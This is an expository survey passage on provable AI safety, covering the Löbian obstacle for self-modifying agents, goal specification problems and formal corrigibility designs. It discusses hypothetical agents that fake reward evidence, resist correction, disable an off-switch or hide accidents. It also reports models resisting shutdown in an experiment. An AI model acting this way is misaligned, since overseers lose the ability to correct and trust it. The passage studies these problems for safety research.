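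One example is a chess program that is rewarded for winning and discovers a bug that lets it change its utility function. A hedonistic program sets its utility to the maximum permanently and then only needs to stop people from changing it back. A realistic program leaves the function alone, because changing it would make its future self win fewer games. The theorem does not rule out the realistic program tampering with the chessboard software to report wins that never happened, because this would change the program's evidence while leaving its goal intact.

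The theorem also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each rewrite will do and can work out the best choice in every situation. A real planner with these abilities would gain little from a better successor.

### Approving a successor without predicting it

If the planner could work out every route its successor would choose, it could choose those routes itself. So it has to approve a smarter successor without knowing in detail what the successor will do. Alignment researchers call this Vinge's principle, after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, and they call reasoning that respects it Vingean reflection. *Vingean reflection* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, which gave them good reason to believe that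 it was choosing moves to win.

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares argued in a technical report (abstract in MIRI's *New report*, 2015) that the usual model of a rational agent, which maximises expected utility, does not respect the principle. To calculate the value of a choice now, such an agent first has to calculate what it will choose later. Fallenstein and Soares therefore studied agents that use formal proofs, because one proof can cover all of a successor's actions without listing them. They doubted that real agents would act entirely on proofs, but considered proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

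In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who worked with MIRI, treat the problem as one of delegation. To an agent that is part of the world, its future self is another part of the environment. Trusting that future self raises much the same question as trusting a new machine, or as people trusting an AI.

### The Löbian obstacle

In their 2013 paper on tiling agents, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked whether an agent that acts only on proofs can approve a successor of the same kind. A design "tiles" if each version would approve a successor like itself, as identical tiles can cover a floor.

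Suppose that the planner reasons in a formal theory T, which includes arithmetic, and takes an action only if T proves the action safe. It considers a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. The obvious argument for approving it is this:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that action safe.
2. Whatever T proves safe is safe.
3. So everything the successor does will be safe.

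The planner can prove the first line by analysing the successor's code. It cannot prove the second, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By Löb's theorem, for any statement S, if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T proves S itself.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent theory containing enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency:

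1. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S is true".
2. Add to T the axiom that S is false, and call the new theory U.
3. U proves that T does not prove S, since otherwise S would be true.
4. If T does not prove S, then adding "S is false" to T causes no contradiction. So U proves that U is consistent.
5. By Gödel's result, U must be inconsistent.
6. So T contradicts "S is false", which means that T proves S.

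For example, the planner can prove "if T proves that driving over the old bridge is safe, then it is safe" only if T already proves that driving over the bridge is safe. The Löbian obstacle is that, to establish the second line of its argument for every action, the planner would have to prove in advance that every action the successor might take is safe. It would then be doing the successor's reasoning itself, which Vinge's principle rules out.

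The planner also cannot use a theory that includes its own trustworthiness as an axiom. By Löb's theorem, that theory would prove every statement, including that driving into the river is safe.

A theory can, however, trust a weaker one. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic together with the planner's model of the roads. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, and let T₂ be T₁ plus the axiom that whatever T₁ proves is true. Three generations of planners could then go as follows:

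- The first planner uses T₂. It approves a successor that uses T₁, because T₂ includes trust in T₁.
- The second planner uses T₁ and approves a successor that uses T₀.
- The third planner uses T₀. It can still choose routes, but it cannot approve a fourth planner that reasons in T₀.

Each generation reasons in a weaker theory than its parent, so the chain eventually ends. A builder could still allow a long series of rewrites by starting with a chain of a billion theories, which a short program can describe, and losing some of them might never affect the planner's deliveries. But the planner could never approve an exact copy of itself, and it would have to give up some of its reasoning every time it improved.

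People outside the system who believe that T is sound can prove that every planner in a line using T is safe, even though the planners cannot. They could also write a rule that allows the planner to approve any successor that uses T. But the rule would cover only the kinds of successor they had foreseen, so a planner that invented a better way of reasoning could not use the rule to approve a successor that reasoned that way. The obstacle differs from Gumbau Mezquita's theorem on self-modification, which concerns algorithms that must judge arbitrary rewrites.

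### The constructions of 2013

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper already contained two ways around the obstacle. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), both produce an infinite sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none reasons in a theory weaker than a chosen minimum.

One of them, nicknamed Marcello's Waterfall, uses an endless list of theories numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each theory has an axiom stating that if its own number passes a test, the next theory is sound. The test might be, for example, that the number does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. Each theory can check its own number with a finite calculation and, if the number passes, prove that the next theory is sound. No theory on the list can prove that every number passes, and this prevents the theories from proving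 their own soundness.

A planner that trusts its successors may put off its task forever, a problem researchers call the procrastination paradox. Suppose the planner has to deliver a parcel eventually, but has no deadline. Today's version can prove that tomorrow's version will make sure the parcel arrives, so leaving the job until tomorrow counts as achieving the goal. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and the parcel is never delivered. *Vingean Reflection*, a summary of a MIRI workshop on the remaining problems, describes this as a direct result of the agent's trust in itself.

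The other construction, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same theory. The theory includes an unspecified whole number, κ, and the planner tries to prove that nothing will go wrong for κ steps. When a successor proves something about κ steps, the planner relies on that proof for only κ − 1 steps, which is enough because the planner has already handled one step itself. This construction also avoids the procrastination paradox, as does a modified version of the Waterfall. But the planner trusts a copy of itself on only some of its goals, and only about later decisions.

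The workshop summary gives three problems that show how limited this trust still is:

- **The copy.** A planner facing a difficult calculation sees an exact copy of itself finish the same calculation and choose a route. It knows that the copy takes only provably safe routes, but it cannot save time by choosing the same one.
- **The notebook.** A planner proves that the bridge is safe and writes this down because its memory is full. A week later it reads the note. It can conclude that it once proved the bridge safe, but not that the bridge is safe.
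- **Self-destruction.** A planner with a strict safety requirement cannot prove that it will be safe in future, so it may prefer to destroy itself. Waterfall agents can avoid this by replacing themselves with slightly different versions, but they would want to do so every time they examined their own code.

The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested a remedy for the notebook problem. The planner could act on "it is provable that the bridge is safe" just as it would on "the bridge is safe", without inferring the second from the first. This works for the notebook, but according to the workshop summary it solves neither the copying problem nor the original obstacle.

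### Keeping part of the system fixed

Another approach is to restrict what the system may rewrite. *Paradoxes of rational agency* considers a second agent that may think but not act, so that the first agent keeps control. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean that it may not change some parts of its code.

Goertzel had proposed a more detailed design of this kind in March 2010. He called a system "steadfast" if it pursues the same goals over a long period, and wanted to separate this property from the question of which goals are good. *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* (2010) takes part of its title from a friend's joke that a self-modifying AI needs a strict parent who keeps reminding it of its original goals.

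In Goertzel's design, an operating program controls the system's actions. A searcher looks for better operating programs, and a predictor estimates what would happen if the system ran each one. A goal evaluator outside the system scores the predicted outcomes, and a fixed metaprogram installs the program with the best expected score. A hard-wired tester checks how well each proposed predictor would have predicted the past. The system can replace its operating program, searcher and predictor any number of times, but not the tester or the metaprogram. The system's goal includes keeping this arrangement in place.

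Goertzel conjectured that one could prove such a system steadfast if the evaluator worked correctly and nobody interfered with the hardware. He got partway through a proof but did not publish one, and he called the theorems he had sketched pretty weak.

The design largely avoids the Löbian obstacle because the metaprogram never has to approve a replacement for itself. In 2013, MIRI similarly suggested that people might design only the top control layer of an early AGI to allow formal proofs. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, Demski's later appeal for help with tiling research, also thought a fixed top level might make useful properties easier to prove while letting the rest of the system become very powerful.

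However, the fixed parts have to be good enough from the start. Demski asked Goertzel whether the evaluator could be a simple program, given that it had to judge the effects of very advanced ones. If improving the evaluator required another AGI, that AGI would need an evaluator too. Goertzel then let the searcher learn faster approximations to a slow, fixed evaluator, but these might fail in situations unlike those in which the system learned them. The predictor has the same weakness, because the tester compares it only with the past. A predictor could have a perfect record and still be wrong about what a much more capable operating program would do.

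Goertzel thought that preserving a formally defined goal was probably not very hard under modest limits on self-modification. He expected more trouble from the evaluator, which would have to keep the spirit of the goal while adapting it to a changing world.

### Trust without proof

People can rarely prove that their later judgements will be right, but they usually expect to know more tomorrow than they do today. Some researchers have tried to use probabilities to give machines this sort of trust in their later judgements.

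In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász studied what a system can believe about its own probabilities. Alfred Tarski had shown in the 1930s that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) explains that such a language can still contain its own probability function. If the system gives a sentence a probability strictly between two numbers, it can be certain that the probability lies between them.

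Suppose a system assigns a probability to the sentence "The system gives this sentence a probability below 1/2." If the probability were below 1/2, the system would be certain of this, and therefore certain of the sentence. If it were above 1/2, the system would be certain that the sentence was false. Both are contradictions, so the probability must be exactly 1/2. The system avoids a paradox because it can never be sure whether the probability is below 1/2, although it can know that the probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, or within any narrower range around 1/2.

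The team proved that such a probability function exists, but a computer could not feasibly use their construction. According to the workshop summary, it suffers from a probabilistic version of the procrastination paradox, and researchers did not yet know whether it overcame the Löbian obstacle.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a method that a computer can run, at least in principle, for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. The method, called a logical inductor, improves these probabilities as it computes for longer. It treats each probability as the market price of a contract that pays one dollar if the statement is true. It sets the prices so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

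If the inductor could already see that its price for a statement would rise tomorrow, a trader could buy today and sell tomorrow. To prevent this, today's price has to match the price that the inductor expects later. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved a self-trust property, which roughly says

P_today(S, given that P_later(S) is at least p) ≳ p.

For example, suppose the inductor assigns a 60% probability to the statement that the shortest tour of 500 addresses crosses the bridge. Conditional on its later self assigning the statement at least 90% after more computation, the inductor's probability rises to about 90% or more. As Vinge's principle requires, this doesn't depend on predicting how the later self will reach its estimate.

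*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that the inductor's self-knowledge must again be slightly imprecise, because the property holds if today's inductor has limited-precision access to its future probabilities and fails if the access is exact. The guarantee also applies only in the long run, so an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. It concerns what the later self will believe, but the planner needs to know what a redesigned successor will do. A successor with good beliefs about routes could still aim for the longest one.

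### Turning Löb's theorem to use

The limited time and memory of real machines do not by themselves remove the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version of the theorem for systems that can search only for proofs of limited length.

But Critch also showed that the theorem can help agents trust each other. Suppose two delivery companies' vans meet at a narrow bridge, where both lose time unless both slow down. Each company's planner slows its van if it finds a sufficiently short proof that the other will do the same. Each decision depends on the other, but both searches succeed. Let S be the statement that both vans slow down. If S has a short proof, each planner will find it and slow its van, so S will be true. The planners can prove this conditional, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem,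 S itself has a proof, which both planners find before slowing their vans.

Earlier schemes for this kind of cooperation required the two programs to be identical, character for character. Critch's agents can cooperate even if their code is very different. This result is a good reason not to see Löb's theorem as only an obstacle, but it covers one specific decision that both agents can analyse in advance. It does not allow a planner to approve a successor's unknown decisions.

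One can also change the logic. Löb's theorem depends on three assumptions about a reasoner: it believes the obvious consequences of its beliefs, it believes that it has those beliefs, and it believes every theorem of its logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow statements that refer to themselves, and proposes two alternatives that avoid the problem. Any such alternative has to weaken at least one of the three assumptions, so its users lose an inference they would normally take for granted.

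### Tiling theorems from 2025

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) returned to agents that maximise expected utility. As they note, Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that such agents would trust their successors. Demski and colleagues sketched proofs that some do.

Demski and colleagues study agents that use updateless decision theory, choosing the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning their situation. In the simplest theorem, an agent chooses its whole policy, meaning its response to every possible observation, at once. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without it. If only outward behaviour affects the results, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify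 itself. Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying, because an agent that has decided everything in advance has no later decisions to trust.

A more realistic agent makes one decision at a time, but it may fail to coordinate with itself. In one of Demski and colleagues' examples, an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it believes it probably chose red the first time, it will choose red again. An agent with this problem has a reason to rewrite itself. They could rule the problem out by assumption, but the agent would then trust itself only because they had assumed its decisions were good.

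Their main theorem does better. The agent knows that its later choice will come from the same decision rule, but not what the choice will be. Under several further assumptions, it does not strictly prefer any modification. The most demanding is that the agent's estimate of how good its later choice will be is at least as high as if it had already found the best option. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

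The theorem also allows only modifications that change one later decision and cannot set off further modifications. Demski and colleagues expect that researchers can relax this restriction, but not remove it entirely for agents that learn. An agent can try a change to one decision and see what happens, but it can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change.

"Does not strictly prefer" also allows modifications that the agent considers equally good. These are harmless if the agent's estimates are right, but otherwise it may accept a harmful rewrite because it sees no difference, as the ignorant planner did.

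A set of research notes, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the most demanding assumption. If the agent underestimates the value of its later choice by ε, a modification can look at most ε better than leaving itself alone. This bound is encouraging, but the agent still has some incentive to modify itself until ε shrinks to zero, and according to the notes, ε must shrink for all possible modifications together. Over many rewrites, a small error that never shrank could add up, as Yudkowsky feared.

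Demski and colleagues would like to base a better theorem on logical induction, but this faces two difficulties. First, updateless agents rely on their earliest beliefs, which for a logical inductor are close to arbitrary. Second, these agents have to assign probabilities to complete descriptions of their own possible beliefs, and at any given time such a description is much longer than any statement the inductor has considered. Demski and colleagues have ideas for dealing with both difficulties, but expect even the improved theorems to be "still woefully unrealistic".

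### Learning after a rewrite

A successor must also keep learning. Suppose the planner uses records of past trips to predict which streets will be slow. With a simple model, a few thousand trips may be enough to guarantee that it will do about as well on new trips as on old ones. If it rewrites itself to use a model that can memorise every trip, its score on the old records becomes perfect, but the guarantee no longer holds.

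*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) examines when a system can rewrite itself without losing such guarantees. The answer depends on capacity, roughly the largest number of examples that a family of models can fit no matter what the right answers are. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) summarises the result: guarantees that hold for every possible source of data survive only if the capacity of all the models that the system could reach by rewriting itself has a fixed limit. A rewrite that improves performance today may exceed this limit.

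The 2026 paper applies this to safety. Human feedback is a finite set of examples, so a system that has outgrown the limit may follow the corrections it receives without learning the general lesson behind them. This could happen even if nobody, including the system, intended to weaken the feedback.

Under this result, a system can lose the guarantee that it will learn and still learn well. Networks that could memorise their training data, for example, usually do well on new examples. The loss matters more for provable designs, because a proof that a successor will learn people's values properly needs some guarantee about learning. The builders could limit capacity, but this would rule out some improvements.

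### Bad goals and faulty machines

All of these methods preserve a bad goal as readily as a good one. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent would also resist people who tried to correct its utility function. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that such an agent also has a formally derived incentive to change the human process that controls its goals, if that process stands in its way. Omohundro's informal argument supports this claim, but the 2016 theorems do not establish it, because their model leaves out the possibility that somebody else changes the agent's utility function.

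Goal preservation can also interfere with learning what is good. Suppose the builders do not know how to write down a friendly goal, so they design a system whose utility function changes as it learns from people. If the system judges the future by its present utility function, it will expect those changes to produce worse results and will prefer to become a system that no longer learns. The builders would instead have to give it a fixed goal that includes finding out what people value. Demski and colleagues hope that tiling theorems could eventually help too, by describing conditions under which an AI trusts people enough not to interfere when they decide to modify it or shut it down.

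The methods also assume that the hardware works correctly. Demski and colleagues leave hardware out of their description of an agent, provided it runs the software faithfully, and Goertzel's conjecture needed a similar assumption. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that an agent has to assume some probability that its memory is reliable, so proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical calculations. This slightly overstates the problem, since a proof still rules out mistakes in reasoning, but it cannot correct a false assumption about the machine. Suppose that the planner stores its goal on three processors and proves that its successor will keep the goal as long as two of them work. If its model treats the processors as independent but they share a power supply, one electrical fault could change the successor's goal even though every step of the proof is correct.

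## Can friendliness be specified precisely enough to prove?

A theorem can show that a goal survives every rewrite, but someone must first specify the goal. Yudkowsky thought this would be very hard because human values have many parts, and leaving out just one can ruin the result. People rarely notice these parts because they apply them without thinking. The owner of a delivery company who asks for fast deliveries won't think to add that the vans must not cut through a playground. A proof won't reveal that a requirement is missing, and if anything, the omission makes it easier to prove that a system meets the specification.

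### The dispute over smiling faces

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to avoid writing the goal down. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then use what these machines had learned as the basic values of more intelligent ones. In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky asked whether such a superintelligence would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

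Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one particular algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. Reinforcement learning is a general framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. Hibbard also thought the scenario contradicted itself, because it required an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. Even a feed-forward network could learn that distinction.

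Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories* that it is easy to tell two pictures apart but hard to decide which of them belongs with the examples labelled "smile". If the positive examples are three human smiles and the negative ones are some frowns, cats, a boat and a car, then both "human smiles" and "anything shaped like a smile" fit the data. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and each can fall inside or outside a category, so a huge number of categories fit any set of examples. Which one the AI learns depends on how it generalises. People reject the molecular smiley faces because they already know that they don't want a galaxy full of them, but the pictures don't contain this knowledge.

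Even a perfect concept of a human smile would not be enough, since a powerful AI could fix people's faces in a permanent smile. In 2004 Hibbard revised his proposal so that expressions of human agreement would refine the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would mass-produce things that resembled programmers agreeing.

Hibbard was right about what a capable system can distinguish. Current models easily tell a smiley face from a person, and can explain why nobody wants a galaxy filled with smiley faces. Yudkowsky's count of categories, like other counting arguments, also doesn't show how likely each possibility is. But a system that understands both categories could still have either one as its goal.

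Engineers might use a trained network as the specification and then prove that an AI always picks the plan the network scores highest. The theorem would be precise, but it would not show that high-scoring plans are good for people. A powerful optimiser would also search so many plans that it would be likely to find ones the network overrates.

### What happens to the parts left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out when an incomplete goal does serious damage, in *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020). They make these assumptions:

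- People care about several attributes of the world, and always prefer more of each.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so at the limit of what is feasible, raising one means lowering another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
- The system's goal rewards some of the attributes and ignores at least one.
- The system keeps optimising until it has got as much as it can by its own goal.

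Under these assumptions, if the system settles into a final state, every ignored attribute is at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the system could lower an ignored attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that it counts, so it would not have settled.

The lowest level might still be tolerable, but a second theorem gives conditions under which it isn't. Suppose that, for any standard, however low, pushing any attribute towards positive or negative infinity eventually makes the world either infeasible or worse than that standard. If an ignored attribute can also fall far enough, the system will end up below any standard people set.

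For example, suppose that people care about the speed of deliveries, x, and the safety of the streets, y, and that x + y can be at most 10. Let the harm to people be

2⁻ˣ + 2⁻ʸ,

so that each extra point of speed halves the harm from slow deliveries, and each extra point of safety halves the harm from dangerous streets. The owner tells the planner only about speed.

| Situation | Speed | Safety | Harm |
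|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Best for people | 5 | 5 | 0.06 |
| Planner's final choice, if safety cannot fall below 0 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Planner's final choice, if safety can fall to −10 | 20 | −10 | 1,024 |

With the planner, harm falls until speed reaches 5, then rises, returning to its starting level at speed 8. An owner who tested the planner only up to that point would conclude that the goal was good.

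The theorems don't apply to systems that stop early or to attributes that don't compete. If a new road makes deliveries both faster and safer, a planner that ignores safety may still improve it.

*Avoiding the Midas Touch* considers two remedies. One is to hold the ignored attributes constant, so that any gain measured by the system's goal is a real gain. In the example, safety would stay at 8 and speed could not rise above 2, so the planner could do nothing. The system would also need to know what to hold constant. The other remedy is for people to revise the goal at regular intervals. At the start, a little more speed is worth 64 times as much as the same amount of safety, so speed is a good goal for a while. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that small changes help people if the goal contains the attributes that currently matter most to them and the system does not lower the others needlessly.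 But the owner has to be able to change the goal before the planner goes too far.

### Near misses

A 2012 post on LessWrong, *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]*, argued that trying to build a friendly AI (FAI) might be more dangerous than not trying. An AI that loved humanity might conclude, through reasoning too long for anyone to follow, that people would be better off dead, and release a virus that made them blissful until it killed them. Another might cut each person's brain in two to satisfy the slightly different desires of its halves. An AI that gave people no special place might leave them alone, much as humans spend some resources on protecting endangered species.

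One commenter questioned whether working towards friendly AI helps, arguing that human error makes it nearly certain that any attempt will miss, and that a design close to friendly AI could be much worse than a random AI that simply kills everyone. Another commenter objected that people are not reliable enough to get that close, and are far more likely to build an AI that just kills them.

How bad a near miss is depends on the type of error. Suppose the van planner gives safety only half its proper weight. It chooses a speed of 5.5 and a safety of 4.5, and the harm is 0.066 instead of 0.0625. With a sixteenth of the proper weight, the harm is 0.13, which is still better than at the start. With no weight, safety falls as far as it can. If a programmer gets the sign wrong, the planner will choose more dangerous plans even when they are no faster. So a wrong weight can be nearly harmless even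 when leaving out the term would be disastrous, at least when each further loss of an attribute hurts more than the last.

A system usually has to care that people exist and be wrong about how to treat them to produce an outcome worse than extinction. Examples of such errors are leaving out boredom and mistaking obedience for happiness. An indifferent system would have little reason to keep people alive and miserable. However, the hope expressed in the post that it would spare people is weak, since humans have driven many species to extinction without disliking them.

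The objection is a good reason not to give a powerful system a nearly complete list of human values with no way to correct it. It's a weaker reason to give up on friendliness, because the alternative is no longer an indifferent AI. Models trained on human writing and feedback are likely to be near misses even if nobody tries to prove them friendly.

### Whose values, and when?

In the problems discussed so far, there is a correct answer that the specification might miss. Großmann argues that alignment has no unique, fixed target because people disagree about what the target should be, it is difficult to find out what they want and what an action will lead to, and the target changes.

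An old puzzle about voting shows why disagreement is a problem for a formal goal. Suppose three residents rank three streets that the vans could use:

- The first prefers Elm Street to Oak Street, and Oak Street to Mill Street.
- The second prefers Oak to Mill, and Mill to Elm.
- The third prefers Mill to Elm, and Elm to Oak.

Two of the three prefer Elm to Oak, two prefer Oak to Mill, and two prefer Mill to Elm. No utility function can agree with every majority, because it would have to score Elm above Oak, Oak above Mill, and Mill above Elm. Großmann cites 2018 work by Peter Eckersley, which used impossibility results of this sort to show that no single objective can meet all reasonable requirements.

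Values also change, and AI can change them. Großmann calls this "performative target shift". If the specification requires the planner to satisfy residents' preferences, whatever they are at the time, the planner could do so by getting them used to traffic. A specification that fixes their preferences on the day of the proof will eventually be out of date.

Judging a system by its results doesn't specify friendliness precisely. Suppose an AI had invented the transformer in 2000. Its developers might have been delighted, but if transformers later caused terrible harm, the AI would count as misaligned in retrospect. Nobody could say how many years to wait before judging it.

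People can still write a specification despite these arguments. The owner of the vans could break the tie by choosing the street with the fewest children, and then prove that the planner follows this rule. Großmann accepts that people can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. But choosing the rule is a moral decision that other people can reasonably reject, and no proof can settle it.

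### Specifying a process

Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that builders could specify a process for finding human values instead of listing them. The AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up together for longer. For example, suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A helpful AI would conclude that Fred wants box B.

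Most cases are harder, and Yudkowsky named three things that can go wrong. "Spread" means the extrapolation is unpredictable, "muddle" means a person's wishes contradict each other, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed, weighted by strength, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to cause it. If there was too much spread and muddle, it would call a programmer or shut itself down instead of guessing.

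This answers part of Großmann's argument, since the process allows for people disagreeing and changing their minds. At a long distance, though, people would find the result incomprehensible, so they could not tell a wise conclusion from an error in the process. They would have to trust the process, which Yudkowsky did not define formally. He described its core as "something complicated", and remarked that one could call a procedure "volition-extrapolating" even if it replaced Fred with a potted plant and interpreted the waving of its leaves.

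If somebody wrote the process down, a proof could establish that the AI carries it out faithfully. Whether it is the right process would remain a moral question. Großmann makes the same point in reply to philosophers who want to align AI with principles that a fair procedure produces, since people would still have to agree on what makes a procedure fair.

### Proving that a system accepts correction

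A less ambitious aim is to prove that the system is corrigible, meaning that people can correct it or shut it down if its goal turns out to be wrong. Omohundro argues that optimisers tend to preserve their goals, which suggests that they will tend to resist correction. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares this to refusing a pill that would make you want to commit murder.

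Uncertainty about its goal can give an AI a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose a planner thinks a route is equally likely to be worth 10 points or −20 points to people. Driving it has an expected value of −5, and switching off has a value of 0. Letting a well-informed person decide is worth 5 on average, because the person will allow the route if it is good and stop it if it is bad. So the planner prefers to leave its off-switch in human hands. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2017. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the result applies only if the AI is already trying to do what the human wants. According to *The Veto Variable*, an AI that can get the person's information elsewhere may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

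Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does not rely on the AI being uncertain. The assistant in this design has five separate scores, in order of priority:

1. waiting for human approval before acting
2. keeping the off-switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing its task.

The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for breaking a safety rule. For example, say the weights are 100, 70, 60, 50 and 1, and the task is worth between −10 and 10. Acting without approval lowers the first score from 1 to −1, which loses 200 points. It can't raise the second score, because waiting already keeps the switch working. Even if it improved the other three scores as much as possible, it would gain only 120 + 50 + 20 = 190 points, so the best policy is always to wait. Nayebi proves that in a single round, every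 optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth, avoids irreversible effects, and then does the task as well as it can.

Real systems would have to learn the scores, so Nayebi also bounds the chance of failure when the scores contain errors. With the weights above, if every irreversible step scores −0.5 or worse, guaranteeing a failure rate below 1% requires the total score for every possible course of events to be accurate to within about 0.008 on a scale from −290 to 170. The assistant must also choose perfectly.

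Nayebi's theorem for many rounds is much weaker than it appears. It requires safety margins larger than anything the assistant could gain in later rounds. Given the other conditions on the weights, this is possible only if the assistant values each round less than a tenth as much as the one before. The bound on failure then grows more than tenfold with each round, so a guarantee for ten rounds requires errors over a billion times smaller than a guarantee for one round does.

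Nayebi proves that corrigibility also doesn't make a system beneficial. An assistant that waits for approval will do harm if people approve harmful actions. To guarantee a benefit in a single round, Nayebi assumes that the human switches the assistant off whenever acting has a lower expected value than shutting down, and that shutting down immediately does no harm on average. Over many rounds, the stated bound guarantees a benefit only if every round achieves the highest possible task score and the system makes no errors.

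The design avoids the Löbian obstacle because any new agent the assistant creates inherits the five scores unchanged. This works only while the scores stay in place. If a hacker rewrites the assistant, undecidability becomes a problem again, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible. In the February 2026 workshop version, Nayebi added a penalty for the assistant changing its own values, and acknowledged that the framework is not a ready-made solution for current language models.

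Other designs make different assumptions. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, proved that a safety layer can make an advanced agent accept changes to its goal and give the agent a reason to protect the layer. The proof covers "non-hostile universes", which contain no force strong enough to break the layer. Vincent Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down and keeping it in a restricted environment (a sandbox) with the shutdown button just outside. An AI able to escape would press the button before it became dangerous. The informal theorem assumes that the AI's abilities don't jump past the stage where it can escape but isn't yet dangerous, that it pursues the goal correctly, and that people don't ignore a shutdown and carry on.

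Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that getting agents to accept shutdown is as hard as some theorems suggest, because a request to stop is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people would take it into account. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time while solving maths problems, but the resistance disappeared in a follow-up with three leading models when researchers explained how to comply. Thorstad also warns that some designs meant to make agents accept shutdown perform badly. One method trains agents to have no preference about how long they run. In a game where pressing a button gives more time to collect coins, such an agent presses it only half the time, however many coins it would gain.

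Corrigibility does not guarantee that the system's actions are good. People have to judge those actions, and they can judge only what they understand. The specification also still contains terms that are hard to define. Defining "irreversible" requires a list of things worth preserving, and defining "truthful" requires a rule for statements that are accurate but misleading. But specifying corrigibility is a much smaller job than specifying everything people value, and a small error may be less dangerous, because a system that accepts most corrections gives people a chance to fix its remaining faults.

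### Proving facts about the program alone

Builders can avoid value words by settling for a structure proof, such as a proof that a stop command always takes effect before the van's next turn. The specification then refers only to code, which programmers can describe exactly.

Proofs like these can rule out a hidden second goal that overrides the first, or a bug that disconnects the stop button, but they don't establish whether the goal is good. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI reliably keeps the goal of having people press its reward button, and eventually fills the solar system with hardware for storing ever larger reward numbers.

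A proof that the stop command works also doesn't show that anyone will use it. A planner that hides its accidents from the owner could leave the command working, because the owner would have no reason to use it. To rule this out, the builders would have to specify what the planner must tell the owner, and the proof would then have to cover more than the program.

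## What does a proof about a model say about the real world?

Proving that a system is safe in the world, and not just that its code is correct, requires a description of the world. Two papers make the most developed case that people could write such descriptions and prove useful things from them. *Provably safe systems*, by the physicist Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, proposes that dangerous machines should act only with a proof of safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), including Tegmark and Omohundro, sets out a more general scheme.

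### Proof before action

Tegmark and Omohundro extend the idea of proof-carrying code to physical devices. Under what they call a provable contract, secure hardware would let a device carry out an action only after checking that the action meets a formal specification. For example, an aircraft's controls would not respond to a command to fly into a building. They expect that the programs on such hardware will generally not be neural networks. Neural networks would discover useful methods, and other AI tools would turn those methods into ordinary code, which is easier to prove things about.

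"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" argues that building systems with mathematically proven safety properties is the only way to control AI of human level or above. The argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that holds in every situation allowed by a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. So if a safety property can't be proved, some situation that fits the axioms violates it, and a powerful hostile AI may find and exploit that situation.

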